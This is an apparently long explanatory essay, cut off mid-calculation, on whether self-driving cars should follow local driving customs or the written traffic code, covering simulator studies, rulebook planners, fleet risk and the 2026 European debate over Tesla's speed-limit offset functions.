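Fifty New York City residents, aged 27 on average, drove through virtual junctions with a headset, steering wheel and pedals. Six more had dropped out with motion sickness. The junctions had no traffic lights, and there were yield signs on both approaches. In each trial an automated car first matched the participant's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. It then behaved in one of three ways:

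- The adaptive car consulted a neural network trained on encounters between two human drivers. It kept slowing down until the network judged that it was appropriate to cross.
- The crawling car, which the researchers intended as one that always yields, slowed to a low, constant speed and drove through once it reached the junction.
- The unyielding car went straight through.

Each participant met all three cars in four layouts. In three, the cars approached at right angles, and one group of participants had legal priority as the driver on the right while the other group did not. In the fourth, both cars were turning left from opposite directions and neither clearly had priority. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how closely the other car's behaviour resembled real traffic, and rated on five-point scales how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. The results cover the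 544 trials, out of 600, in which participants had noticed the other car.

| | Adaptive | Crawling | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (0–10) | 8.27 | 7.30 | 7.41 |
| Hesitance, relative to the adaptive car | – | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Relaxation, relative to the adaptive car | – | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| Stress, relative to the adaptive car | – | +0.49 | +0.78 |

Participants were more relaxed and less stressed with the adaptive car than with either of the others. They hesitated less with it than with the crawling car, but no less than with the unyielding one, whose behaviour was easy to read. Having legal priority made no significant difference to the ratings overall, but it changed how much the other car's behaviour affected hesitance.

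The interviews showed that a common act can be unpopular. Of the 34 participants who commented on the unyielding car, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. The researchers asked people who reacted strongly whether they recognised the behaviour, and all but two said they did and expected to meet it regularly in New York. One participant rated an encounter as very stressful and gave it 10 out of 10 for familiarity. A program that counted how often New Yorkers drive like this could take it for a local norm.

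Twelve participants commented on the crawling car, mostly to say they couldn't tell whether it would stop. It reminded one of them of meeting Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, where the two cars would sit facing each other for up to 30 seconds. People had little to say about the adaptive car beyond "it was fine".

The interviews also suggested which rules the drivers thought they were following. Asked what decides who yields, 46 of the 50 mentioned who arrives first, 36 mentioned which way the other car is turning, and 30 mentioned its speed. Only four mentioned the formal rule that when two cars arrive together at an uncontrolled junction, the driver must yield to the car on the right. Most believed that a car turning left has to wait for one going straight, even one coming from the side. The law does require left-turning drivers to yield to oncoming traffic, so the drivers may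 have applied a half-remembered rule too broadly.

Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the published results cover what participants said, not how they drove. The experiment also doesn't compare custom with law, because none of the three cars consistently followed the right-hand rule by stopping clearly for a car from the right and otherwise going. The crawling car never properly gave way, and the unyielding one ignored the rule. The results show that drivers prefer a responsive car to an unresponsive one, but they don't show how people would have rated a responsive car that kept to the traffic code. Yang and colleagues expect their adaptive car to do less well in a place with a different driving culture.

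### Other evidence of what people expect

A machine needs evidence of how people judge an act to tell whether the act is expected or merely common. Several sources can provide this evidence, but each has a weakness.

- **Honks and other complaints.** These are informal sanctions, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to follow it. Their experiments didn't include any. Honks are also ambiguous.
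- **Reactions to people who comply with the code.** If drivers object to someone who obeys the written rule, they probably expect something else. If they object to someone who breaks it, the behaviour may be common but isn't accepted.
- **What people say.** Interviews can reveal expectations directly, as they did in New York. However, drivers flatter themselves in surveys, and long-standing residents often can't put their own customs into words.
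- **What the police tolerate.** An offence that officers see every day and ignore may be locally accepted. They may also be ignoring it for practical reasons, as at merges in Utah.

Reactions to compliance are particularly useful because an automated vehicle can collect them just by obeying the law. Once it has copied the local habit, it no longer sees how people treat those who don't follow it.

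### Ten full stops

In this invented example, most drivers in a town roll slowly through a particular stop sign. A self-driving car that always stops completely has to infer whether the drivers behind it expect it to roll or whether rolling is just common there. Suppose drivers honk at 30% of full stops where rolling is expected, and at 5% where it is merely common. The car makes ten full stops with another car behind it and gets three honks.

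Each honk is six times as likely if rolling is expected (0.30/0.05). Each silent stop is slightly less likely if rolling is expected (0.70/0.95, or about 0.74). Multiplying these together gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the ten stops favour one explanation over the other:

6³ × (0.70/0.95)⁷ ≈ 25

If the vehicle initially assigned a 20% probability that rolling is expected, its prior odds were 1:4. Multiplying by 25 gives odds of about 6:1, or a probability of 86%.

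The calculation is sensitive to small changes. With two honks instead of three, the odds would be slightly below even. With three honks in a town where people honk at 15% of full stops anyway, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2, and the odds would still be 1:2 against. The vehicle therefore needs an estimate of how readily local drivers honk before it can interpret the honks. The calculation also assumes that the stops are independent evidence, which they aren't if the same commuter honked all three times.

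Even with good estimates, the 6:1 odds apply only to a narrow claim. A honk shows that the driver behind is impatient, not that people generally approve of rolling. Pedestrians waiting to cross may be glad that the car has stopped, but they have no horn, and drivers who don't mind waiting stay silent. The odds also don't determine whether the vehicle should start rolling.

### Moving to a new city

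All this evidence is local, and software trained in one place does worse in another. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained only on recordings from Boston. Its paths differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. Letting the software adapt during the test recovered between a tenth and just over a third of the lost accuracy.

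Much of this loss comes from differences in the roads rather than in customs. Singapore drives on the left, and its roads are laid out differently. Wang and colleagues tested how far a vehicle can adapt using only a map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. They took a policy that had learned to drive by imitating people in Boston, filled a simulated Singapore with copies of it, and let the copies practise. A copy earned points for reaching its destination and lost points for crashing, leaving the road or straying too far from the original Boston style. The success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version, and the share of attempts that ended with the car off the road fell from 36% to under 1%. Most of the original failures were therefore failures to follow the road, which the cars learned to do without examples from local drivers.

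This kind of practice isn't a reliable way to find local customs. Copies of one policy that practise together may settle on either stable outcome of the crossing game, and the penalty for straying pulls them towards whatever people do in Boston. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture. They also measured the driving's realism by comparing it with recorded human paths, which doesn't directly cover horns, signals or courtesy gestures.

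Another approach is to train the software on many cities at once and tell it which one it is in. Without that information, the same scene, such as a red light before a right turn, leads to different actions in San Francisco and New York, and the network has no basis for choosing which to copy. In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) combined recordings from ten American cities and Singapore. Their system, AnyD, takes in a camera image, the car's speed, a navigation instruction and a label for the city. The label changes how much weight the network gives to different features of the image. AnyD's predicted paths were on average 1.05 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.16 metres for the same planner without the label or the accompanying extra training.

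Zhu and colleagues use the Pittsburgh left to explain why location matters and show a case in which AnyD yields to a car making one, but they don't report how often it does so. In Pittsburgh as a whole, AnyD's average error was 1.12 metres, slightly worse than the 1.09 of an older system that didn't use location. That average covers thousands of ordinary moments, so it is very little evidence of how well AnyD handles a custom that lasts two seconds at the start of a green light.

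Companies also report learning local habits. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) says that its vehicles drive slightly slower up steep hills in San Francisco because residents do, and that they choose where to wait before a turn at each junction based on where other drivers wait. These are descriptive norms, and neither conflicts with the law, so copying them carries little risk. Waymo gives no figures for how well its vehicles match local drivers or whether anyone would mind if they didn't.

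Wayve has published the most about moving driving software between countries. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its software performed nearly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. Training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone. EVMagz reports that the software's performance in Japan doubled within a month, with local recordings making up 1% of the data. By 2026, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, the company had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without first tuning the software for any of them.

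These results suggest that driving skills transfer well and that local data can help a lot, but they are weaker evidence about customs. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) notes that the doubling in Japan was on the company's internal metric, and none of these reports gives separate results for situations where local custom differs from the code. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's results as showing that a large model can manage in cities that resemble its training data, and that cities with distinctly different traffic still require local recordings.

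S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo details supervised autonomous robo-taxi trials in Tokyo* reports that crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu operate Waymo's vehicles while the system adapts to the city's roads. These professional drivers could provide evidence that recordings lack, because they can say when the car has done something legal that other Tokyo drivers would find rude.

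## Choosing between the local norm and the written rule

If one of those Tokyo crew members reports that the car did something legal but rude, the engineers learn about a custom, but they still have to decide whether the car should follow it. That decision is hardest when the custom is illegal. Suppose a delivery truck in an invented town is parked on a narrow street and blocks the only lane in the car's direction. The oncoming lane is clear, but a double yellow line separates the two. Local drivers routinely cross the line to get around such trucks, although the town's traffic code forbids it and makes no exception for obstructions.

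In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a similar case to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. In a short video, an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The road has a double yellow line, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger needs to get to a meeting. Only one expert, a Dutch researcher on the legal side of automated driving, explicitly said the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because driving slowly behind the cyclist disrupts traffic, frustrates passengers and stresses the cyclist.

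The interviewers asked what would happen next, so the experts who said what *ought* to happen were volunteering an opinion. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals. The interviews are therefore more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of how common each opinion is among experts. Together, these experts and the engineers who build such vehicles have defended four answers.

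### Always obey the code

The legal researcher noted that today's automated vehicles follow traffic rules and thought companies should keep programming them that way. Other experts added that obeying the law makes a car predictable and gives it a clear standard when the right action is uncertain. Anyone can look up what such a car will do, and its manufacturer doesn't get to choose which laws are worth obeying.

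Following only the code also has a practical advantage, since a car that does so can't act on a custom it has wrongly inferred. Such mistakes were common in the simulated orchard, where the newcomer inferred more false rules than real ones.

Some planners work this way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break one. In a no-passing zone, it disables lane changes for overtaking. A car with this planner could only wait behind the truck or turn round.

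The main objection is that traffic codes rely on people using judgement. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) compares the road to a workplace where staff "work to rule". Employees protest by following their contracts to the letter, and the disruption shows how much the work depended on informal practices.

Laws can also conflict with each other, so even a car that ignores every custom needs some way to rank the laws. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car with an emergency vehicle behind it and a solid line beside it. The car can cross the line to let the vehicle through, or keep its lane until the line becomes dashed, and there is a legal reason for each. The paper resolves the conflict by making the car's preferences depend on the legal context.

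In most everyday cases, though, strict obedience costs only time. Ten minutes behind a truck is annoying, but it isn't a disaster.

### Match the surrounding traffic

Drivers are safer when they can predict each other, and they base their predictions on what people usually do. One of the interviewed experts, an American safety consultant, argued that an automated vehicle should adjust to the speed of the traffic, even if that differs from the posted limit, when rigid compliance would increase the risk. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) uses recorded traffic to measure how far drivers depart from the rules on speed and safe distance. It finds that they keep strictly to neither, and concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of human behaviour as well as the rules. However, a car can use that knowledge to predict other drivers without copying them.

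Matching traffic can mean copying bad habits, such as the unyielding driving that New Yorkers in the simulator recognised but often called reckless. The safety consultant thought the car should follow the rules at a roundabout even where human drivers routinely ignore them, and so wanted it to match traffic only where that is safer.

### Depart only under stated conditions

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from their interviews:

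- The vehicle must always put safety first.
- Where strict legality would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should do the practical thing, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure needs tight limits and a higher-priority value to justify it.

This is close to what people mean by good driving. Engineers also write the conditions down before the car sets off, so outsiders can check them. One expert wanted automated vehicles to log events such as driving through a red light, which would also let people see whether a car had kept to its conditions.

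But a company that writes its own list of exceptions has in effect written a second traffic code. The second guideline is also permissive, since a passenger who is late for a meeting could appeal to efficiency on every trip. Entering the oncoming lane always adds some risk, so safety is never "fully" maintained. Yet another expert noted that a car allowed to take no risk might never move. The guideline needs a numerical limit on the added risk, which Suryana and colleagues don't give.

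### Obey, and ask the authority to change the rule

Tennant and colleagues interviewed a computer scientist at a self-driving car company who considered the rules of the road incomplete and sometimes illogical. If the company's own rules were good, he or she asked, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?" In 2019, McDermid and colleagues, writing with another developer, proposed a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, public and machine-readable set of driving rules. It would specify when a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, whether it may mount the pavement and when it may drive through faulty traffic lights.

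An exception in the written rule that permits the local norm removes the conflict between them. A British expert in the cyclist study said that the law there already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so they expected the car to overtake. Such an exception is public and applies to human drivers too, which makes it fairer than a private arrangement for one company's cars.

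However, changing the law is too slow to help someone who has to choose now. Utah took eight years to turn its advice on merging into law. Many customs are also too local to write into law, such as one that holds only at rush hour on one road near Ann Arbor.

The other worry is that companies now proposing rules to suit their own vehicles could influence the law as motoring organisations influenced Britain's first Highway Code in 1931. Tennant and colleagues recount that these organisations advertised on the Code's covers. The Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of one of them, preached tolerance for speeding drivers and wanted more control over how pedestrians crossed the road. Tennant and colleagues therefore want the trade-offs debated democratically.

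### How a rulebook ranks the options

The most developed version of the conditional answer is the rulebook, a set of driving rules with a priority order for deciding which to break first when a car can't follow them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues designed it for the cars of their employer, nuTonomy, and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

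Each rule *r* is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent over the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. No outcome is ruled out in advance, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if the following holds:

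for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

Whenever *x* does worse on some rule, it must do better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The car compares two outcomes on the top rule, and on the next rule only if they tie.

Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least by a given measure. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) demonstrated it with an autonomous golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) also opens with a broken-down vehicle in the lane. It ranks the path that ends back in the lane above others that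 avoid a crash and make similar progress.

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a stationary vehicle is in the car's way. The basic rulebook ranks getting past it above both staying in lane and leaving enough room, but doesn't rank those two against each other. The planner squeezed past inside the lane when the engineers ranked staying in lane higher, and crossed the lane boundary when they ranked leaving room higher. The designers imagine an international rulebook that each region completes with its own rules, such as which side to drive on.

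They also suggest learning some low-ranked settings, such as how much room to leave, from local drivers while keeping the higher-ranked safety rules fixed. This is a cautious way to admit custom, because a low-ranked rule only decides between options that the higher rules can't separate. It therefore doesn't help with a custom that contradicts the law. If the yellow line ranks above the custom of driving round trucks, the car will never cross the line to follow the custom, but if the custom ranks higher, the car will cross whenever the custom applies.

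Writing a full rulebook is also a lot of work. Censi and colleagues' cars used about 15 rules in 2019, and the team estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so the team proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups.

### The blocked lane in numbers

Suppose the car in the truck example has only two rules, "never cross the line" and "do not obstruct traffic", and the first ranks higher. Crossing breaks the first rule and waiting doesn't, so the car waits. The length of the wait doesn't affect the comparison, so the car would wait overnight if the truck stayed that long. This ranking is plausible, since *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tests a planner that ranks staying on the correct carriageway above arriving on time.

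If the order is reversed, the car crosses to avoid any delay, even when the truck driver is back in the cab and starting the engine.

An obvious remedy is to attach a penalty to breaking each rule, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) does. The simplest way to use the penalties is to add them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay adds 1 point, crossing the line adds 60, and the risk of a head-on crash adds 100,000 multiplied by its probability. On a straight, clear road with a crash risk of one in a million, crossing adds 60.1 points. The car waits if it expects the truck to leave within a minute and otherwise goes round it, which seems sensible.

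If the truck is just before a blind bend, the risk is one in a thousand, and the penalty for crossing is 60 + 100 = 160 points. If the driver needs ten minutes to unload, the penalty for waiting is 600 points, so the car pulls out into a lane hidden by the bend.

Making the crash penalty ten times as large doesn't fix this. Crossing at the bend then adds 1,060 penalty points, and the car pulls out if the expected wait is more than about 18 minutes. A long enough delay outweighs any finite penalty. The car's choice also depends on details unrelated to danger. If 20 other cars are queuing behind and their time counts too, each second of waiting adds 21 points, and with the original penalty the car crosses at the blind bend to avoid a wait of eight seconds. Halder and colleagues criticise weights for similar reasons, saying that the right values depend heavily on the scenario and that people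 easily misread them.

The car therefore has to apply a limit on acceptable risk before weighing its options. It discards every manoeuvre above the limit, say a one in 100,000 chance of a serious crash, however much time the manoeuvre would save. The limit can't be zero, or the car would never cross. The car also has to treat all risks below the limit as equal, because otherwise it would always choose the slightly safer option and the lower-priority rules would never matter.

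Censi and colleagues' rule about leaving room has this shape, since it scores zero once the gap is wide enough and otherwise counts only the shortfall. Using the same device twice gives a workable rulebook for the truck:

1. Don't exceed the risk limit.
2. Don't obstruct traffic for more than a minute.
3. Don't cross the line.
4. Keep the total delay short.

| | Clear road, 30-second wait | Clear road, 10-minute wait | Blind bend, 10-minute wait |
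|---|---|---|---|
| Line above obstruction | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Obstruction above line | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Added penalties | Waits | Crosses | Crosses |
| Four-rule rulebook | Waits | Crosses | Waits |

Local custom can inform the one-minute allowance, since drivers in some towns are more patient than in others. It also affects the risk, because oncoming drivers who expect cars to come round parked trucks will slow down for them. But it can't raise the limit, so at the blind bend the car waits until somebody moves the truck, no matter how many local drivers pull out.

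### How people judge a broken rule

Under a strict order, a trivial breach of a high rule outweighs a serious breach of a lower one, a weakness the truck example doesn't show. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, found that observers don't judge driving this way. The researchers, most of them at the automated-vehicle company Motional, made simulated videos of a car passing through 92 traffic situations in different ways. They showed 65 experienced North American drivers two versions at a time and asked which was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

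In one pair, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The researchers' rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the close pass was the better choice under its rules. All 14 people who saw the pair chose the car that strayed.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a high-ranked violation when it falls below a threshold learned from such data. The planner by Halder and colleagues has a similar effect because it sorts violations into steps before comparing them and treats those in the same step as tied.

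The rulebook did well, given that experts wrote it without seeing the participants' answers. It matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, while the typical participant matched that preference on 84.1%. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the answers, reached 82.3%. But in one pair where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, the random forest and a simpler learned model both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, while 29 of the 34 people who compared those videos chose the opposite. Some of the other five may not have seen what happened, since the videos didn't always show clearly whether there had been a collision.

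This is the best argument for ranking safety by hand and learning only the priorities below it. But the participants only watched videos of a car in sunny weather, on streets with no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and nobody in the videos reacted to what the car did. Participants could also judge one version "more reasonable" even if both were unacceptable.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines exceptions to the familiar rule of waiting your turn. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Participants read short stories, 25 in all, about people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. They said whether skipping was acceptable and estimated how long it would delay the line, how much the person would gain, how much the others would lose, and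 what would happen if people could always skip the line for that reason.

In the researchers' examples, a customer who has dropped a soup spoon can probably go to the counter for another without queuing, and so can someone who wants a glass of tap water. Someone who wants to buy a soda probably can't, even if serving it takes no longer than pouring the water, so the length of the delay can't fully explain who may skip the queue.

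Awad and colleagues propose that people combine three kinds of thinking. They start from the rule, but may override it because breaking it would lead to a better outcome, as when someone shoves a stranger out of the path of a train. They may also override it because the person the rule protects would agree, as when someone takes a little coffee from a colleague who would want the same favour another day.

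One way to look for such agreement is universalization, which means asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" The researchers credit the idea to earlier work by Levine and colleagues. If everyone who wanted a soda went to the front of the line at a deli, there would be no line left. Few people visit a deli only for tap water, so letting those who do go to the front does little harm.

Universalization gives a fairly clear answer in the case of the truck. If every driver went round when the oncoming lane was visibly clear, traffic would flow and few people would object, but if they all did so at blind bends, some would crash. However, the answer depends on how one describes the act. "Everyone crosses double yellow lines" sounds alarming, while "everyone passes parked trucks with 200 metres of clear road ahead" doesn't, and since both describe the same manoeuvre, a company that wants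 a convenient answer can always pick the narrower description.

The study is also about what people think is right, which it distinguishes from what *is* right. Most drivers, for example, might well approve of a custom that endangers pedestrians.

### When a whole fleet makes the same choice

Universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, is a thought experiment for one driver but close to a forecast for a self-driving car company, because every car with the same software will treat the same situation in the same way. Suryana and colleagues also contrast human drivers, who settle such trade-offs case by case, with engineers, who have to settle them for all their vehicles at once.

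A risk limit that looks strict for one manoeuvre may be too loose for a fleet. A driver who goes round one truck a day for 50 years, with a one in a million risk of a head-on crash each time, does so about 18,000 times and has a lifetime crash risk of just under 2%. A fleet of 10,000 cars doing the same would make 3.65 million of these manoeuvres a year and should expect three or four crashes annually. If the risk each time were at the limit of one in 100,000, the fleet should expect about 36.

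Ten thousand human drivers who each took the same risk would have just as many crashes, so the total isn't by itself a reason for machines to be more cautious than people. But a company can estimate that total in advance and is choosing it on other people's behalf. Also, if its software misjudges the speed of motorcycles at dusk, every car in the fleet does too, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. On the other hand, one update can correct the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

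A fleet can also change the custom it is trying to follow. If enough of the cars on a road always go, or always yield, other drivers may do better to adapt. Cars that drive round every parked truck make it easier for delivery drivers to park in the lane. If the cars always waited instead, they would cause jams, and the police might move the trucks, or other drivers might just overtake the whole queue.

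Tennant and colleagues warn that software tends to make soft rules rigid and uniform across places that differ. A human driver's idea of enough room for a cyclist varies with the road and the weather, whereas a programmer may choose one distance for every town. A fixed distance can be an improvement, since cyclists might prefer a guarantee to a driver's discretion. But a custom copied into a fleet may last longer and spread further than it would among people.

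### Five tests and where they conflict

These arguments and studies support five questions about any departure from a written rule:

- **Who bears the risk?** A departure is easier to defend if the people it endangers are the ones who gain from it. The passenger gains from passing the truck, but an oncoming motorcyclist shares the danger.
- **Do the people affected expect it?** They can prepare for an act they expect, and they may have accepted it as a fair exchange, like the colleague with the coffee.
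- **Can the car undo it?** A car that has edged out can pull back in. One that is already alongside the truck can't.
- **Does the act still serve the rule's purpose?** The line is there to prevent head-on crashes, so a long, clear view matters. But the road authority may know of a hidden dip that the car's sensors can't see into.
- **What happens if the whole fleet does it?** Both the number of crashes and the effect on other people's behaviour count.

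Crossing the line on the straight road does reasonably well on all five tests, as long as the view really is clear. Many other customs pass some and fail others.

In the Pittsburgh left, the oncoming driver expects the turn, but the pedestrians crossing the side road bear much of the danger and have no say in it. A self-driving car that relied only on other drivers' expectations would fail to account for these pedestrians.

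One of the experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues thought that an automated vehicle should stop at a red light even when the junction is empty, to show integrity and respect for shared norms. Going through would do no harm, since the light is there to keep crossing traffic apart and there is none. But custom and the law both require stopping, so a car that reasoned only from the purpose of the rule would break both.

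Keeping an act reversible can make it harder for others to understand. A driver who creeps out from behind a truck can retreat at any moment, but oncoming drivers have to guess whether the car is coming. Waiting for a long gap and then going decisively is easier for them to understand, but the driver soon can't turn back.

On a fast road where most drivers speed, one car that keeps to the limit may be a hazard, because drivers behind it have to brake or overtake. If a fleet of thousands of cars kept to the limit, they would slow the traffic down, and that hazard would largely disappear. Matching the traffic may be safer on each trip but also keep everyone driving faster than they otherwise would.

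Settling such conflicts requires ranking the tests, which repeats the rulebook problem at a higher level. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and consider the order of everything below it open to discussion. They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

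## What regulators allow automated vehicles to do

In 2026 European regulators had to consider whether a car's software should be able to exceed the speed limit, as many human drivers do. The software was Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe that autumn. It steers, brakes and chooses manoeuvres on motorways and city streets, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once.

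### Two ways to exceed the limit

The European version has two functions that can take the car over the speed limit. "Speed Offset" lets the driver set a margin above the limit the car detects. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explained in June that this margin could be as much as 50%, which allows 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The car keeps adapting to the road and traffic, and may exceed the limit, but it doesn't hold that speed as cruise control would.

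With "Contextual Max Speed", the software chooses the speed and adjusts it to the traffic flow. Traficom describes it as a fallback for when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla makes a broader request in *Article 39*, its published safety case for European approval, where it asks to drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions" even above the detected limit.

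An automated car may read a speed limit of 50 while traffic does 65, either because it has misread a 70 sign or because the other drivers are speeding. If it has misread the sign, the speed of the traffic helps it find the formal rule. If the other drivers are speeding, matching them means copying a descriptive norm.

Speeding is common enough in Europe that it will often be the reason traffic is moving faster than the limit a car has read. According to conclusions from a 2020 seminar, published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023), 35–75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads, depending on the country, and 23–59% do on motorways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car reads the limit too low on 5% of roads, and that traffic is much faster than the reading on 95% of those roads and on half of the roads where the reading is correct. When traffic is much faster than the reading,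 the chance that the car has misread the limit is then only 9% (0.0475 out of 0.5225). If the car consults traffic only when it already has reason to doubt the reading, and the chance of a misreading is 50% before it does so, that chance rises to 66%. Contextual Max Speed is therefore much easier to defend as a fallback for an unreadable sign than as a general permission to keep up with traffic.

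### From the Dutch approval to a postponed vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. Some of FSD's features are incompatible with existing European rules, so RDW used a procedure for new technology that requires the manufacturer to demonstrate at least an equivalent level of safety. The approval was initially valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries may recognise it, and a committee of EU member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole bloc. An extension requires the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population. The Danish road authority told Reuters that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it (Claims Journal, 2026).

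RDW had tested the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* cites over 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million km of European driving, and concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly rather than yearly. This is serious scrutiny, but the conclusion concerns the system as a whole. A car could pass such a comparison because it brakes earlier than its driver would, even if its speed functions made it less safe than it might have been.

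Within three weeks, on 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration urged the committee to vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed the speed limit. It wrote that letting automated systems do this systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". According to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026), Sweden's transport agency had been "quite surprised" to learn that FSD could exceed posted limits.

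Estonian officials also worried about speeding, but they recognised the Dutch approval because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark recognised it too, and its road authority stressed that drivers are responsible for their speed.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road-safety organisation in Brussels, opposed both functions. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026), it argued that Speed Offset was unlawful and asked the Commission and member states to reject Contextual Max Speed too.

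Germany's transport ministry sought a compromise with Tesla. They agreed that the car may drive up to 10% above the speed limit, and the ministry wanted the product renamed because it considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. The supervising driver would have to set the margin manually, according to Herger (2026) in *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*. The 10% margin seems to be a concession to how people usually drive, since many drivers would regard 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as ordinary, though few would regard 75 km/h that way.

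On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the margin also resets to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default.

The reset may matter as much as the cap, because drivers now have to decide to speed on every trip. Under the old design, a driver could choose a margin once and keep speeding for months without thinking about it again. The margin is off by default, but drivers can still turn it on, so the change only partly meets Sweden's demand and ETSC's.

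Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, after its agency had spent months on the question (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). The EU-wide vote is still pending as of 5 December. Officials moved the committee's meeting from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December, and its draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). On 4 December, Tessier still gave the 15th as the likely date (*Tesla FSD*, 2026). The Commission wants further safety-related changes before any approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, so the vote could be delayed again.

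The committee's decision will affect other carmakers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the committee authorises the exemption, the Commission must then propose changes to the UN regulation on driver assistance. Traficom expects these changes to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC complains that a closed committee is in effect making policy for the whole industry. The complaint is fair if that policy includes how far a machine may follow drivers who break the law, since Censi and colleagues wanted an informed public debate on such priorities.

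### Whether matching traffic is safer

Tesla argues that a car that keeps strictly to the speed limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. An Electrek columnist who uses the system in North America makes the same point, saying that nobody wants a robot driving at exactly 50 while everyone else passes it at 60.

In September 2023, a researcher from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre told a UN working party on automated vehicles that widely varying speeds on the same road lead to more crashes. One slow car in fast traffic adds to this variation. But the researcher also concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of selected ones (GlobalAutoRegs, *Assessment of speed variance*, 2023). This supports slowing all traffic as much as it supports letting assisted cars keep up.

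A simple calculation shows how the two connect. Suppose traffic in a 50 km/h zone averages 60, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 6. Now replace a share *p* of the cars with ones that drive at exactly 50, and assume that nobody else reacts. The variance becomes

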